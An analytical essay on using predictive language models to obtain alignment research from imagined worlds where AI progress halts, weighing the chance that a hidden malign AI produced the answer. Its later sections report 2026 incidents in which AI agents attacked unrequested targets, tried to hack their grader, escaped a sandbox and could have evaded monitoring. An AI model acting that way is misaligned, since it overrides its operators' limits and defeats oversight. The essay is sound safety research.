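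Some forecasting researchers no longer rely on instructions to the model. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests models on official figures before their release. *DatedGPT* (2026) and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describe models trained only on text from before a set date.

### Starting where the training data ends

Jermyn had reached a similar conclusion by July 2022, when he decided to allow only premises about observations later than the training data. This restriction rules out the ban in 2000, and he acknowledged that it leaves much less room for building other worlds.

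Hubinger and colleagues suggest a narrow kind of counterfactual present, set between the end of a model's training data and the model's construction. If the data ends in January and the operator uses the model in October, the operator can describe an invented February that nothing in the data contradicts. This changes only a few months, which is not enough time for much research. It also may not fully deal with the model's own existence, because the model's predictions could be uncertain about when developers built it and include it too early.

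The operator also needs to know when the training data actually ends. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the cutoff dates developers publish are unreliable for this purpose, and that a model's knowledge can extend up to a few months past them. An invented February might then contradict the training data. The model's release date is a safer limit, but waiting for it uses up most of the window.

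To gain more time, Jermyn proposed conditioning on future events, an approach he called "Redirecting Civilization". The operator first conditions on events that make advanced AI very unlikely for a while, such as restrictions on the supply of chips, and then on social changes that lead people away from AI for much longer. Jermyn imagined a new religion whose followers find dignity only in the fruits of human work. If enough people joined it, they might put their effort into something like human space exploration instead of AI research.

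He insisted that advanced AI must already be very unlikely in the predicted world before human values start to change. Many large changes in values, all pointing away from AI, would look suspicious on their own, and the most likely explanation might be a deceptive AI secretly manipulating humanity. That explanation is much weaker if advanced AI was already very unlikely when the changes began. The order in which the operator types the premises doesn't matter, because a predictor that weighs all its evidence correctly would reach the same conclusion either way.

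Even in the right order, the proposal can't reduce the risk below the baseline, because a malign AI that already exists could fake the chip restrictions as well as the religion.

Jermyn wanted the operator to introduce the social changes gradually, perhaps a month at a time, and use the model to look for a likely path on which people alone turn society away from AI. But a path of small steps can still be unlikely. If each month's change has a probability of one half, a year of them has a probability of about one in 4,000, which is already below the invented baseline of 0.05%. The search helps only if it finds changes that were quite likely to happen anyway.

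### Can a model predict 2,000 years?

Patient Research and Redirecting Civilization both depend on a model predicting the results of very long research. One commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* thought this belonged in science fiction, because a faithful simulation of 2,000 years would take an enormous amount of time and a faster one would drift far from anything likely to happen. The commenter also found it unclear whether the simulation would start at the dawn of history, in 2000, or at the moment when a researcher in the year 4000 has the crucial idea.

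The commenter also doubted that a capable model would work this way. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, finds the final shape without simulating the folding. A language model might likewise predict the textbook directly. If so, the commenter saw no reason the long story would be safer than simply asking for an alignment textbook with proofs.

Jermyn replied that he was using "simulation" loosely, to mean only that the model can predict observations as if they came from a simulation. He imagined a model with a detailed understanding of how people think and a basic one of the physical world. It would represent the fragility of human bodies, for example, but not individual cells. He thought it plausible that such models would exist, with enormous computing resources, before AI became a serious threat.

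A reader of the follow-up post raised the related concern that people would probably build dangerous AI before anyone had a model able to predict a thousand years. Jermyn wasn't sure, but he had some hope because a model that steps through history needs only twice the computation to predict twice the time, and one that takes shortcuts needs less. Good results over short periods might also persuade people to fund longer predictions.

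This answer works for a model that steps through the years, but an ordinary language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether its prompt mentions two years or 2,000. Adding centuries to the premise can lead it to predict better researchers, but the model still hasn't done 2,000 years of research. The operator could have it write out the intervening research in stages before the textbook. Hubinger and colleagues expect step-by-step work to help, because it gives the model more computation and breaks one hard prediction into easier ones. They also warn that a model may recognize its own earlier output, which would give it reason to predict an AI author.

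The commenter's objection about safety is weaker. A plain request doesn't specify who wrote the textbook, and an AI could easily have written a very good one. The ban is meant to make human authors more likely, and it can do this even if the model skips the intervening centuries, as long as its predictions treat the ban as real.

The length of the history should still match the model's ability. Hubinger and colleagues advise against asking for work beyond what a model can produce, since this makes an AI author more likely without improving the answer. They suggest listing premises from most to least likely, measuring the quality of the work under each, and stopping when it no longer improves. If a model's alignment research is no better after 2,000 years of predicted history than after 50, the extra 1,950 years only add risk.

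### Comparing several textbooks

Jermyn recognized that he might have underestimated how much time or money alignment needs. If so, the most probable worlds that fit the prompt could be ones where somebody did build an advanced AI, or where the researchers are confused. He proposed producing several textbooks from slightly different scenarios, with different timelines, resources and restrictions, and comparing them. The operator would also run the textbooks' proofs through proof checkers built in our world. He expected this to catch any obvious failures.

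Comparing the textbooks would catch errors that differ from one to the next. If one book depends on a theorem that another refutes, at least one is wrong. A proof checker would find an invalid step in either, but it can only establish that a conclusion follows from the book's definitions. If every textbook defines "aligned" in a way that leaves out something people care about, the method may fail even if all the proofs are valid.

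Agreement between the textbooks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all come from one predictor. If the predictor falls back on actual history whenever its prompt describes a ban, the textbooks will agree because they all rely on the same existing research. Varying the length of the ban or the size of the budget won't reveal this. And if the predictor expects every textbook to be written by a malign AI with similar aims, the books may well share a subtle flaw.

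Hubinger and colleagues also consider running similar predictions and taking a majority vote. Suppose each of three textbooks independently has a 10% chance of coming from a malign AI. The chance that at least two do is only 2.8%, so the majority is usually safe. But the chance that at least one does is about 27%, and somebody has to read or process all three to compare them. Hubinger and colleagues therefore note that voting helps only if a malign answer does no serious harm before the vote, which might not hold if the model predicts that the AI would try to hack the computers it is running on. Voting also works better for short answers than for textbooks, since two sound textbooks could solve alignment in different ways and have little in common to vote on.

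## AI progress stopped by chip shortages, disaster or war

The machine learning ban in Patient Research lasts only while people keep enforcing it. AI progress could also stop because of an event that nobody chose, or that somebody chose for other reasons. In July 2022, Jermyn suggested a US ban on exporting chip designs, which he called "No More GPU's" after the graphics chips used to train AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare, a large rise in the price of computing, and an all-out nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. These events only have to slow AI substantially without being too unlikely by the predictor's estimate.

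A shock creates time for research only after it happens. If an earthquake destroyed the chip factories last month, researchers have done no more work by today than in the actual world. The operator could place the earthquake ten years ago, but that would contradict the training data, as a ban in 2000 does. Placing it just after the training data ends avoids the contradiction, but the operator would then have to ask the model what researchers write over the following years. If the shock turns out to be mild, somebody might build a dangerous AI in that time.

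### A cause unrelated to AI

Suppose the predictor's premise includes several years without a major new AI system. A malign AI secretly holding back its rivals could explain the gap. If the premise also includes reports of ruined chip factories, they offer a more ordinary explanation and make a malign AI less likely.

An earthquake is also about equally likely whether or not a malign AI exists, so if such an AI couldn't fake the reports, the malign share would stay at the baseline however rare the earthquake was. Faking an earthquake seems much harder than faking a research paper, because it takes seismograph readings, photographs, company accounts and posts by millions of people rather than one document. A superintelligent system that controlled what reached the training data might still manage it.

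Some of the other shocks are less independent of AI than they look. Chip prices rise when factories produce less, but also when AI companies compete for chips. A predictor given only a headline about record prices may well infer an AI boom, so the operator would need to add evidence that production had fallen.

War poses a similar problem. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips. A predictor whose forecasts reflected this view would treat a missile attack on TSMC as evidence that very powerful AI already existed. An earthquake could destroy the same factories without being evidence of powerful AI.

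### What each shock would stop, and for how long

American companies design most AI chips but have them made abroad. A ban on exporting the designs would force them to build factories at home, which Jermyn expected to delay chip production by a few years. TSMC has since been building factories in Arizona, so the delay would probably be shorter today. Researchers could still do almost all alignment research under the ban, since they could run experiments on current models with their existing computers.

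An earthquake has to be extraordinarily destructive to have a comparable effect. Fortune (2024) reported that TSMC had recovered 70% of the tools in its factories within ten hours of a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in April 2024. After a magnitude 6.4 earthquake in January 2025, TSMC (2025) found no structural damage to its factories, though it had to scrap some unfinished wafers, the silicon discs it cuts into chips. In its annual report, TSMC put its losses from that winter's earthquakes at about NT$5.3 billion after insurance, less than 2% of its revenue for January alone.

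Hubinger and colleagues propose testing how language models respond to the suggestion of an earthquake in Taiwan. Earthquakes there in 2024 and 2025 caused little delay, so that premise alone does not imply a long one. Losing every unfinished wafer would set production back roughly three months, while rebuilding destroyed factories would take about three years. But TSMC's main sites are spread along the island, so one earthquake is unlikely to destroy them all. An operator who wants a long delay has to describe much greater damage, which is much less probable.

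A war over Taiwan could do that damage and also scatter the engineers who know how to run the factories. Other countries could replace the buildings in a few years, but relearning the work might take a decade. Alignment researchers elsewhere could continue with the computers they have, if their governments and funders still cared about the subject during a major war.

High computing prices would slow AI development without stopping it, because the richest companies could still pay. Academic and non-profit researchers would lose access first, so this premise could reduce alignment research more than it reduces work on making AI systems more capable.

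A severe solar storm would interrupt AI development mainly by cutting off power. It would disturb the Earth's magnetic field and drive currents through long power lines, which can damage grid transformers. Blackouts might last days, or perhaps a year or more in places that need new large transformers. Most chips would survive, and AI development would resume when the power returned. Researchers could work on theory in the meantime, but they would gain little time unless the damage was exceptional.

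An all-out nuclear war could delay AI for decades by destroying factories, power stations, universities and AI companies at the same time. Survivors could still develop theory and run small experiments. They would also have an advantage over researchers in a world that banned machine learning in 2000, because they would remember today's language models and might still have copies of the papers about them.

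### How likely the shocks are

Published estimates for solar storms vary widely. *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (Riley and Love, 2017) puts the chance of a storm on the scale of the 1859 Carrington event within the next ten years at 10.3% under one statistical model of storm sizes and 3.0% under another. The 95% confidence interval for the higher figure is 0.9% to 18.7%. A 2020 study reported by EarthSky put the chance at 0.7% per year. *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic "Big One"*, from the funder Open Philanthropy, gives only 0.70% per decade, up from its earlier estimate of 0.33%.

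In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Early in the war in Ukraine, forecasters recruited by the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35% (*Russia-Ukraine Conflict*).

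The formula used for the published alignment solution also gives the malign AI's share of the answers here. The calculation uses the same invented baseline of 0.05% and again assumes that a malign AI can fake any observation. Riley and Love's higher estimate of the chance of a Carrington-scale storm within one particular year is about 1.1%, so if an operator asks for such a storm, the malign AI's share is about 4%. The experts' forecast for a nuclear catastrophe comes to about 0.25% per year, which gives a share of about 17%.

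| Event | Source of the estimate | Chance per year | Malign AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues | about 5% | about 1% |
| Carrington-scale storm | Riley and Love, higher estimate | about 1.1% | about 4% |
| Carrington-scale storm | Riley and Love, lower estimate | about 0.3% | about 14% |
| Carrington-scale storm | Open Philanthropy | about 0.07% | about 42% |
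| Full-scale nuclear war | Metaculus forecasters, for 2022 | 0.35% | about 13% |
| Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people | experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues | about 0.25% | about 17% |
| Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people | superforecasters surveyed by Williams and colleagues | about 0.05% | about 50% |

The invasion of Taiwan has by far the lowest share because the experts thought it quite likely, with a median estimate of 25% by 2030. But the formula assumes the event has nothing to do with AI. If the model predicts that China would attack because of an American lead in AI, the invasion raises the probability of a dangerous AI, and the real share is higher than 1%.

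The other rows also overstate the chance of AI progress stopping, because they count every such event, including those that wouldn't stop it. A Carrington-scale storm might cause only a few days of blackouts. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues spread the nuclear risk roughly evenly over five conflicts, including those between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran. A war in South Asia could kill 10 million people without destroying any major AI company or chip factory.

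Williams and colleagues also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked about a much larger catastrophe, in which nuclear weapons reduce the human population by at least 10%. The forecasts for 2030 work out to about 0.11% per year from the experts and 0.056% from the superforecasters. The malign share is about 31% with the experts' figure and 47% with the superforecasters'. Hubinger and colleagues defend nuclear war as a premise by saying that it is "not that unlikely". That may be true of nuclear war in general, but the probability of a war large enough to stop AI for decades is close to the invented baseline.

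### Systems that already exist

None of these shocks removes an AI system that already exists. A trained model is a file, and a company can keep copies of it in several places. Closing the chip factories doesn't delete those copies or switch off the data centers that run them. Even a nuclear war would probably leave some computers working. If the predictor assigns some probability to a malign AI already existing, reports of a disaster could mean either that the disaster happened and the AI survived it, or that the AI invented the reports.

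The premise of a shock therefore lowers the risk that someone builds a malign AI during the research period, but raises the risk that the answer comes from one that already exists. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator wants ten more years of research. The predictor gives a 10% chance that someone builds a malign AI in that time without a shock, and a 1% chance with one. If the shock has a probability of 1%, the premise raises the share of answers from an existing malign AI from 0.05% to about 5%, and the total risk falls from about 10% to about 6%. If the shock has a probability of only 0.05%, the total risk rises to about 50%, and the operator would do much better to ask about the next ten years without a disaster.

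Progress can also continue on the chips that survive. Developers who can't buy more computing power have a strong reason to use their existing chips more efficiently, and they can improve training methods without a new factory. The predictor might therefore describe a world with fewer chips but better software. Events since 2022 support this concern.

### A partial test of the chip premise

Jermyn considered a ban on exporting chip designs a fairly mild premise. He wrote that the United States had a long history of misguided protectionism and that its government could call AI chips a national security issue. On 7 October 2022, less than three months after his post, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced limits on China's ability to buy and manufacture certain high-end chips, giving national security as a reason (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced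 Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022).

Jermyn's ban would have stopped American companies from sending designs to foreign factories, cutting off chips for developers everywhere, including in the United States. The actual October rules targeted China's chip, advanced computing and supercomputer industries. They also restricted what US persons could do and extended US control over some products made abroad, according to a Berkeley Lab summary for its staff. Nvidia could still send its designs to TSMC and sell the finished chips to American AI companies.

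The controls did not halt AI progress. Lawfare describes accelerating progress at the leading US laboratories. In China, the controls seem to have limited hardware much more than software. The Hudson Institute cites estimates by the Institute for Progress that US production of AI chips in 2026 will be equivalent to about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, against 62,000 to 160,000 for China's Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's factories and still estimated that the chips it produces in 2026 will have only 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Yet Lawfare puts Chinese models only a few months behind their American competitors.

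These figures don't show that chips are unimportant, because Chinese companies also use chips not made by Huawei. Smuggling was serious enough that CSIS, a Washington think tank, called preventing it a condition for the controls to succeed in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. CSIS concluded that controls could at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. AI Frontiers, in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), credited six years of restrictions with a commanding US lead in some respects but doubted whether their effect would last.

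After the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that it claimed to have trained cheaply, Brookings argued that US chip export controls might be accelerating China's progress. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies focused on efficient models and wide adoption partly because they had limited computing power and capital. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, so the size of their effect remains uncertain. But Chinese developers did not fall far behind the frontier despite a severe shortage of domestically made chips.

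Jermyn's premise remains untested, because the US never banned exports of chip designs to everyone. He was right that the government might restrict chip exports in the name of national security. But suppose an operator in July 2022 had given a very accurate predictor only a headline about new US restrictions on AI chip exports. The predictor would probably have described something like the October rules, since the US was most likely to adopt rules like those. In the world it described, AI companies would have continued to advance.

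Even a realistic cause in the premise therefore doesn't guarantee the intended effect. The operator could add the effect to the premise, for example with reports that chip sales had collapsed and that no laboratory had trained a larger model for three years. Such reports make the premise less probable, but the plan already depended on a ban that actually stops AI, so the earlier calculation was too optimistic if it used the probability of the export ban alone.

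### Research from a world nobody wants

The nuclear war premise can be useful, though it looks perverse, because the predicted researchers only have to write the solution down. Hubinger and colleagues note that the survivors might have no use for their research, since nobody around them would be building advanced AI, but the operator has AI systems to apply the solution to.

Somebody in that world must still want to do the work. After a nuclear war, most survivors would be busy with food, shelter and medicine, and might not see a problem caused by machines that no longer exist as a priority. The operator could add evidence of a surviving institute with funding and a library. But if only one such war in ten leaves one, the premise becomes ten times less probable. With the experts' estimate of 0.25% per year, this raises the malign share from about 17% to about 67%.

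The research also has to appear in the data the model predicts, and a nuclear war might destroy both the internet and the companies that collect text from it. Hubinger and colleagues leave open the question of how a model's output would change if its prompt reported that the internet no longer existed. Every detailed account of a large nuclear war in the training data also comes from a novel, a film or a planning exercise, so a prompt describing such a war may lead the model to predict another fictional account.

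Other people could also find something in a predicted world and use it in the real one. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a government could ask a predictor for weapon designs from a world where global war had prevented advanced AI. Terrorists could ask about a world where a pandemic had prevented it, and then build the virus that caused the pandemic.

An operator's own estimate is also least reliable for war, because a predictor that models international politics well may assign a major war a far lower probability than people do. There is less reason to expect its earthquake estimates to differ from those of seismologists. The survey by Williams and colleagues weakly supports this, since the superforecasters' estimate was lower than the experts', which was lower than the US public's median of 10%. If a predictor put the chance lower still, at 0.005% per year, the malign share would be about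 91%, while an operator who trusted the experts would expect 17%.

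## Frontier AI paused by decision

Governments or companies could also stop AI progress on purpose. Suppose an operator shows a predictive model reports that the whole world has stopped training frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and then asks what alignment researchers are publishing. A deliberate halt would leave those researchers' universities, computers and power supply intact, whereas a nuclear war would scatter the researchers. Whoever ordered the halt presumably also wanted alignment researchers to use the time.

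Researchers would still have today's models to study, which may be the main attraction of this premise. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pausing made little sense in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. He recalls that models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception. Studying their alignment risks felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He finds current models far more informative. If he is right, a year of research after a halt in 2026 is worth more than a year after a halt in 2023, and much more than a year under the ban beginning in 2000.

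A deliberate pause, like an unplanned shock, gives researchers more time only after it begins. The operator must therefore either set the start of the pause a year or two in the past or ask the model to predict what people will write a year or two from now.

### Four explanations for a halt

The predictor has to infer why training stopped before it can predict what the researchers write. The following example uses made-up prior probabilities for four causes.

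| Cause of the halt | Invented probability before the reports | Share once the reports are given |
|---|---|---|
| Governments react to a serious AI incident | 3% | 60% |
| Governments agree on a treaty without an incident | 1.5% | 30% |
| The economy or the chip supply collapses | 0.45% | 9% |
| A malign AI secretly controls events | 0.05% | 1% |

The four causes have a total probability of 5%. The reports the operator supplies rule out the other 95% of worlds, so each cause's probability is divided by 5%. The malign AI's probability therefore rises twentyfold, from 0.05% to 1%.

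The argument behind this example comes from *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. Lucassen and Hubinger illustrate it with a model that treats it as unlikely that people "got their act together all of a sudden" and raises its estimate that an AI is behind the scenes. As before, the example assumes that a malign AI would always fake the evidence, and it leaves out the chance that the reports are fiction.

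The cause of a halt affects the research as well as the risk. After a serious incident, researchers would have a failure to explain, and much of the new money would probably go to preventing that kind of failure. Governments might classify the most useful findings. A treaty without an incident would probably lead to more work on inspection, since each country would want to know whether the others were complying. After an economic collapse, there might be little money for any research. An operator who asks only about "a halt" gets a mixture of these worlds, and in most of them an incident caused the halt.

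Suppose the operator prefers the treaty and adds that governments halted AI "by treaty, with no incident". This rules out the first and third rows of the table. The treaty stays at 1.5%, and the malign AI stays at 0.05% because it could fake a treaty too. The malign AI's share is now 0.05 out of 1.55, or about 3%. The documents describe a calmer and better organized world, but the answer is three times as likely to come from a malign AI as it was before the addition.

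This is why Lucassen and Hubinger advise keeping conditions broad. Thinking through particular mechanisms, as was done for the table, still helps an operator estimate how likely a halt is, but the prompt shouldn't include all of them.

An exception arises when a detail rules out a dangerous cause. In the table, every halt after an incident counts as safe, but a serious AI incident is evidence that somebody had built a dangerous system. Suppose one incident in twenty leaves a malign AI at large that can interfere with later research. Those worlds have a probability of 0.15%, which raises the malign share of the plain halt from 1% to 4%. The treaty premise, at about 3%, is then slightly safer than the plain halt. The two premises are equally risky if about one incident in 27 leaves such an AI at large.

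The result also depends on how likely a treaty is without an incident. If that probability is only 0.3%, asking for a treaty gives a malign share of about 14%.

### Asking for a halt or waiting for one

Someone who wants research from a world that paused frontier AI could also campaign for a real pause, or wait for one. Lucassen and Hubinger ask when it is better to have a model predict a plan's results than to carry out the plan.

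With the numbers in the table, an honest halt, meaning one without a malign AI behind it, has a 4.95% chance of happening, so someone who waits for one will probably never see it. The operator's premise excludes the worlds without a halt, and 99% of the halts sampled from the predictor are therefore honest. The operator accepts a 1% chance that a malign AI wrote the answer.

This advantage depends on the low baseline. If the predictor instead gave a 50% probability to covert control by a malign AI, and the honest causes kept their proportions in the remaining worlds, an honest halt would have a probability of about 2.5%. Only about 4.7% of the sampled halts would then be honest.

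Asking still looks almost twice as good as waiting because the 2.5% for waiting counts every world that a malign AI already controls as a failure. Lucassen and Hubinger leave those worlds out. In a world without a malign AI, an honest halt has a 4.95% chance. This is slightly better than the 4.7% from asking, because the predictor may still assign some probability to a malign AI even if the operator's world has none.

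The break-even point follows from their formula for the safe share, *nx* / (*nx* + 1 − *n*), where *n* is the predictor's probability that no malign AI exists and *x* is the plan's chance of success in a world without one. Waiting succeeds with probability *x*, so asking is better when:

*n* > 1 / (2 − *x*)

Asking about a halt with a 4.95% chance of happening is better than trying to carry it out only if the predictor's baseline probability of a malign AI is below about 49%. For a plan with a 90% chance of working, the baseline has to be below about 9%. Asking therefore makes more sense the less likely a plan is to work. In 2022, Lucassen and Hubinger thought the baseline was low enough that asking was usually the better choice, unless someone came up with a very good plan or the model needed much more recent training data.

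Lucassen and Hubinger also argue that the operator should never use a premise whose probability is below the odds of a malign AI multiplied by the odds that the best alternative succeeds. If the alternative is to wait for a halt, these odds are about 0.0005 and 0.052, which gives a limit of about 0.003%. The probability of the plain halt is far above this. If the alternative has a 90% chance of success, its odds are nine to one and the limit rises to 0.45%, so the treaty, with its invented probability of 0.3%, would fall below it. They warn against using premises close to the limit, because that would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

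The comparison overstates the value of asking about a halt, because a predicted halt yields only documents, not inspectors or a working agreement. Text might still capture some of a real halt's political value. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest requesting an instruction manual for AI policy that worked, which in a halted world could be the treaty's inspection procedures or a history of the negotiations. A person can also ask the predictor while campaigning for a real halt, although under Lucassen and Hubinger's assumptions a single answer from a malign AI would make the campaign irrelevant.

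### Three kinds of risk

Lucassen and Hubinger divide the ways to fail into three risks. Timeout risk is the chance that somebody builds a dangerous AI before anyone has solved alignment. Simulation risk is the chance that the predictor's answer is its guess at what a malign AI would write. The third, other downside risk, is the chance that the people trying to prevent a disaster cause it themselves, for example by building a powerful AI that turns out to be misaligned.

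They list several ways to trade one risk for another. Asking for a paper that trusted researchers have approved with high confidence lowers the downside risk but raises the simulation risk. Asking for a world where researchers have a long uninterrupted period to think lowers the timeout risk but also raises the simulation risk. A predicted pause is a trade of this second kind.

Such a trade can improve the overall odds even when one risk rises by as much as the other falls. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the timeout risk is 60%, the other downside risk is 20% and the simulation risk is zero. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 32%. Lowering the timeout risk to 50% and raising the simulation risk to 10% improves the chance to 36%. The gains stop when both risks reach 30%, at a chance of about 39%. Nobody was relying on predicted worlds in 2022, so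 the simulation risk was very low, and Lucassen and Hubinger reasoned that operators could accept more of it in exchange for a lower timeout risk.

How much a pause helps depends on how close the race is between alignment research and dangerous AI. In one toy example, alignment research needs 35 years on average and dangerous AI arrives after an average of 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates are independent, alignment comes first only about 8% of the time. Ten extra years of research would raise that to 50%. A predicted halt would improve the odds as much as a real one, because delivering the research ten years early has the same effect as delaying the AI by ten years.

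Short pauses do little in this example. Six weeks would raise the chance from about 7.9% to 8.1%. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for in his essay would raise it to about 10% or 13%. He expects such a delay to help far more, and he may be right, since his timeline is much shorter than 25 years. When the whole race takes only a few years, the dates are less spread out and each additional year matters more.

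### Pauses and calls for pauses

The 5% in the example is invented, but events since 2023 give some indication of how likely a well-informed predictor would consider a halt. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies carried on, and no government imposed a pause.

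Companies paused frontier AI work in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. A day later, Siegler (2026) described the whole frontier as "sort of paused" in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, but noted that there was no formal agreement to pause.

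OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The changes included the offline environments that OpenAI describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

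On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, as saying that no safety or security incident caused the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

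One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and was presenting the normal gap that follows as a sacrifice. Another answered that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The delay is partial. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, although it has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work.

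All of these were decisions by single companies about their own models, and a halt at one company is very different from a worldwide halt. A company that stops alone also puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes OpenAI's complaint that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it couldn't tell whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave a numerical example. If things have an 80% chance of going well when your company moves fast, but only 60% when somebody else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely, though the same company could still sincerely want everyone to stop together.

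### What governments and companies have asked for

Even the best-known calls to slow down do not ask for a halt. Amodei's September essay adopts the phrase "pacing the frontier", which Siegler had discussed in August. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He writes that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. His three steps are evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

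Two days after Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for an AI slowdown, President Trump rejected the idea, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said that "negative forces" were predicting things that won't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also dismissed new guardrails, saying that all the United States needs is a smart president (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

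In November, Amodei (2026) went further in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does want the US government to be able to stop development temporarily for safety reasons. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones.

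Some people doubt that a company can slow the AI race while leading it. In the November essay, Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, though he concedes that its lead also accelerates the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this strategy draws other companies into a race on capabilities as well as safety, and that the safety standard Anthropic offers them is still badly inadequate. A predictor working from thezvi's view would forecast that voluntary pacing does little to bring a halt closer.

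A law or treaty is somewhat more likely than it was in September. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) judged then that significant safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. In November, Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, which The Business Times thinks made safety legislation more likely. But requiring audits and waiting periods is much easier than halting frontier AI worldwide, which would also need China's agreement.

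If Garekar is right, an incident should get most of the probability in the example, and the treaty's 1.5% may be too high. The pauses of 2026 also suggest that incidents lead to action, since both of OpenAI's pauses followed one, but they don't suggest that the action lasts. An 11-day pause at one company wouldn't give alignment researchers much time, so the 3% has to refer to something much worse than anything that happened in 2026.

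The same events may also have raised the predictor's baseline for a malign AI. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A predictor trained on these reports has more reason than one trained in 2022 to consider it possible that a hidden AI controls world events, although none of the reported events amounts to that. If the baseline in the table were 0.5% instead of 0.05%, the malign share of a plain halt would be about 9%.

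### Making the halt explicit

The real pauses create a practical problem for the operator. In 2022, a headline about an AI company pausing its training would have been startling. A predictor trained on news from late 2026 would have several such headlines in its training data, all about limited pauses. Given another, it would most likely predict one more delay of a few weeks. This premise is fairly probable, and its malign share is close to the baseline, but the world it leads to is hardly different from ours.

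The operator therefore needs evidence that the halt is worldwide and has lasted. For example, the documents could include inspectors' reports from several countries, or two years of company accounts with no spending on new training runs. But this evidence also rules out honest halts that end early. If only one honest halt in ten lasts two years, the total probability of the honest causes in the table falls to about 0.5%, and the malign share rises from 1% to about 9%.

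Hindsight might help an operator choose a more likely premise. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest training a model on data up to some past date, then conditioning it on a plan that people could easily have followed but didn't. The best candidates are choices that depended on chance. The operator could train a model on data up to late September 2026, when OpenAI had paused, and describe a world where the pause grew longer and other companies joined it. Nothing in the training data would contradict this, because the data would end before OpenAI resumed. This premise also departs less from real events than a treaty that nobody was negotiating, though how much less depends on whether OpenAI's rivals were at all close to stopping. The operator would still have to ask what researchers wrote over the following years.

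### A halt in training leaves AI systems writing

A halt in training, like a chip shortage, leaves existing models running. OpenAI's September pause covered the internal use of its frontier models as well as their training, but the company distinguishes these research settings from customers' use of its released models. If governments banned only new training runs, people would keep using chatbots to write articles, code and research papers. They might use them more than before, because companies that can't build a better model have good reason to sell the one they have.

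This undermines the premise's purpose of making people the most likely authors. Unlike a ban beginning in 2000, a halt in 2026 starts with AI systems that already do technical work. The Business Times mentions that such systems have solved long-standing mathematical problems, and Amodei attributes much of the recent acceleration in AI to AI's growing ability to help build its successors.

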